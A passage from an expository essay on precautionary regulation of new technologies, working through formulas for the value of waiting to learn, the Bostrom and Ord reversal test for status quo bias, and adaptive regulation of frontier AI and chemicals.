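The other three conditions are matters of degree. For the running example, in which the old technology's limit is 180, the new technology's limit depends on them as follows, if the other conditions hold fully:

| What varies | Limit on L for the new technology | When the premium disappears |
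|---|---|---|
| Chance q that waiting brings an answer | 180 − 90q | q is 0 |
| Share k of the loss that remains after withdrawal | 90/k | k is one half or less |
| Chance s that a delayed technology never returns | 90 + 90s | s is 1 |

When several conditions hold only partly, the premium shrinks quickly. Deploying now is worth 18 − 0.1L(1 − q + qk), since the regulator can withdraw the technology early only if the answer comes. Waiting is worth 9q(1 − s). The limit is therefore

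(180 − 90q(1 − s)) / (1 − q + qk)

If the chance of an answer is 50 percent, three quarters of the loss would remain, and the chance that the technology never returns is 10 percent, the limit is about 159. This is a premium of about 13 percent, compared with a factor of two in the ideal case.

A stated time matters partly because long waits bring diminishing returns. In Gan's model of pausing frontier AI, each month of safety research removes a fixed share m of the danger that remains, so a pause of δ months does as much good as

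(1 − e^(−mδ)) / m

months at the value of the first one. With his m of 0.086, a one-year pause is worth about 7.5 such months, a two-year pause about 10 and a ten-year pause fewer than 12. A limit without an end date can also outlast its reason. After Anthropic raised the idea of a worldwide AI pause in 2026, the information systems professor Jungpil Hahn objected that a pause without exit criteria is little more than a deferral, according to NUS School of Computing's *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*.

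These conditions limit the argument for waiting much better than they limit ambiguity aversion. With a probability range of 0.05 to 0.15, the worst-case rule would refuse technologies with losses between 113 and 180 until someone narrowed the range, even though they are worth having on the best estimate. The objection that these arguments would condemn every new technology is therefore strongest against a premium based only on unknown odds. A regulator can reduce the problem by imposing such a premium only while someone is gathering the evidence.

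### A premium on ignorance

The formulas above depend on how much people could still learn about a technology, not on its age. With Bernanke's urns, for example, one more marble changes the estimate more when there are few marbles. An old, untested substance can therefore qualify for a premium based on these arguments, while a new, well-tested one need not. CFCs had been on sale for more than forty years when Molina and Rowland raised the alarm. A new vaccine that tens of thousands of volunteers have taken in trials may have better-established short-term risks than a herbal remedy that people have used for centuries.

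Actual laws often go by a technology's age instead. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let about 62,000 chemicals already in use stay on the market without new tests, but required makers of new chemicals to notify the Environmental Protection Agency before starting production. There was little more evidence about some of the old chemicals than about the new ones.

There is good reason to treat an old, untested substance differently from a new one. If its harm happens only once, when people first use it, stopping now would not undo the loss. A limit makes sense only for harm that people could still avoid, such as the damage from each further year of exposure to asbestos. Stopping can also be expensive for people who have built their work around the substance, a cost that rarely arises with new products.

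People may also favour familiar things for no good reason. A survey of Californian electricity customers compared a group with reliable service to a group with cheaper, less reliable service. In the first group, 60 percent chose to keep their own service and 6 percent chose the other group's. In the second group, 58 percent chose to keep their own and 6 percent chose the reliable one. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, took this as evidence of status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the present one.

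Bostrom and Ord test for status quo bias by asking people who think that raising some quantity would be bad whether lowering it would also be bad. Those who say yes should explain why the present level is the best available, since most possible levels could be improved by a small change in one direction. If they can't, they may be biased. Bostrom and Ord's example was human intelligence. People who feared the effects of safely raising it would also fear the effects of lowering it.

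The objector can answer in several ways, such as by showing that the change itself would have drawbacks. For these cases Bostrom and Ord added a "double reversal test". In their example, a poison in the water supply slightly damages everyone's brain, and people restore their intelligence with a permanent gene therapy. Years later the poison starts to disappear, which would make everyone cleverer than they were before the poisoning. Hardly anyone would put poison back into the water to prevent this gain, so it is hard to explain why people should refuse the same gain if nobody had been poisoned.

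Bostrom and Ord wrote that uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses from a change exceed the expected gains, which agrees with the result for a one-off choice. But they did not consider the value of waiting to learn, which gives a good answer to their test. Someone can oppose both publishing an AI model's weights and deleting every copy without thinking that the present situation is the best possible, because keeping the weights private leaves both options open, while either change would rule out the other. Bostrom and Ord also noted that the test is less decisive when the proposed change is very large, as it could be with frontier AI.

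A similar test can show whether a regulator is responding to ignorance or to novelty. If the new substance had instead been on sale for thirty years without being studied, and the old one were a recent, thoroughly tested invention, a regulator concerned with ignorance would still apply the stricter limit to the untested substance, after allowing for the expense and disruption of withdrawing something already in use. If the regulator would relax the limit just because that substance was familiar, the original limit was a response to novelty.

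### Limits that change with the evidence

The opposing slogans in this dispute are the precautionary principle and the "innovation principle", which asks regulators to consider how a rule would affect innovation. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, a working paper that no journal has reviewed, argues that weak versions of the two are compatible because both require regulators to count the expected cost of wrongly stopping a good technology and the expected cost of wrongly allowing a bad one. In Kaivanto's model, regulators stop the technology when the ratio of the first cost to the second is low, allow it when the ratio is high, and wait and monitor when it is in between.

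The running example shows the same pattern. The expected cost of wrongly stopping the technology is 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the expected cost of wrongly allowing it is 0.1L, so the ratio of the first to the second is 180/L. For the old technology, the light is green above a ratio of 1 and red below it. For the new technology, suppose a one-tenth-scale pilot would reveal the truth while risking a tenth of the harm. The light is then green above 2, amber between 2 and about 0.18, and red below that. The chance to learn creates the amber zone, which includes some cases that would otherwise have been green and others that would have been red.

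Kaivanto recommends regulatory sandboxes to bring a risky AI system into the amber range, but this approach works only if a small trial cannot cause the whole loss.

*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), which draws on work by the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener, recommends rules of this changing kind as the default for emerging technologies. Four features set such technologies apart:

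- Regulators know little about them at first.
- They keep changing.
- They may have extreme harms or benefits.
- People may react to the rules by evading them or by turning against them politically.

Regulators should therefore review and update their rules as they learn. For extreme outcomes, the paper adds that they should first specify the harms they fear and then use scenarios to plan for them, because it would be too late to adapt once such a harm appeared. This weakness of learning by review matters most for the losses that frontier AI might cause.

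An updating rule also needs a safeguard against false confidence. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, an earlier version of their work on speed limits, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) studied a developer that learns privately as it scales up a technology. If disasters are rare and sudden, every stretch without one makes the developer a little more optimistic, and it continues past the point where a regulator with the same beliefs would stop. A tax on development does not reliably prevent this, and the worst-case losses are unbounded. A firm cap prevents it if the regulator raises the cap only when its own beliefs change, and not because the developer has become more confident.
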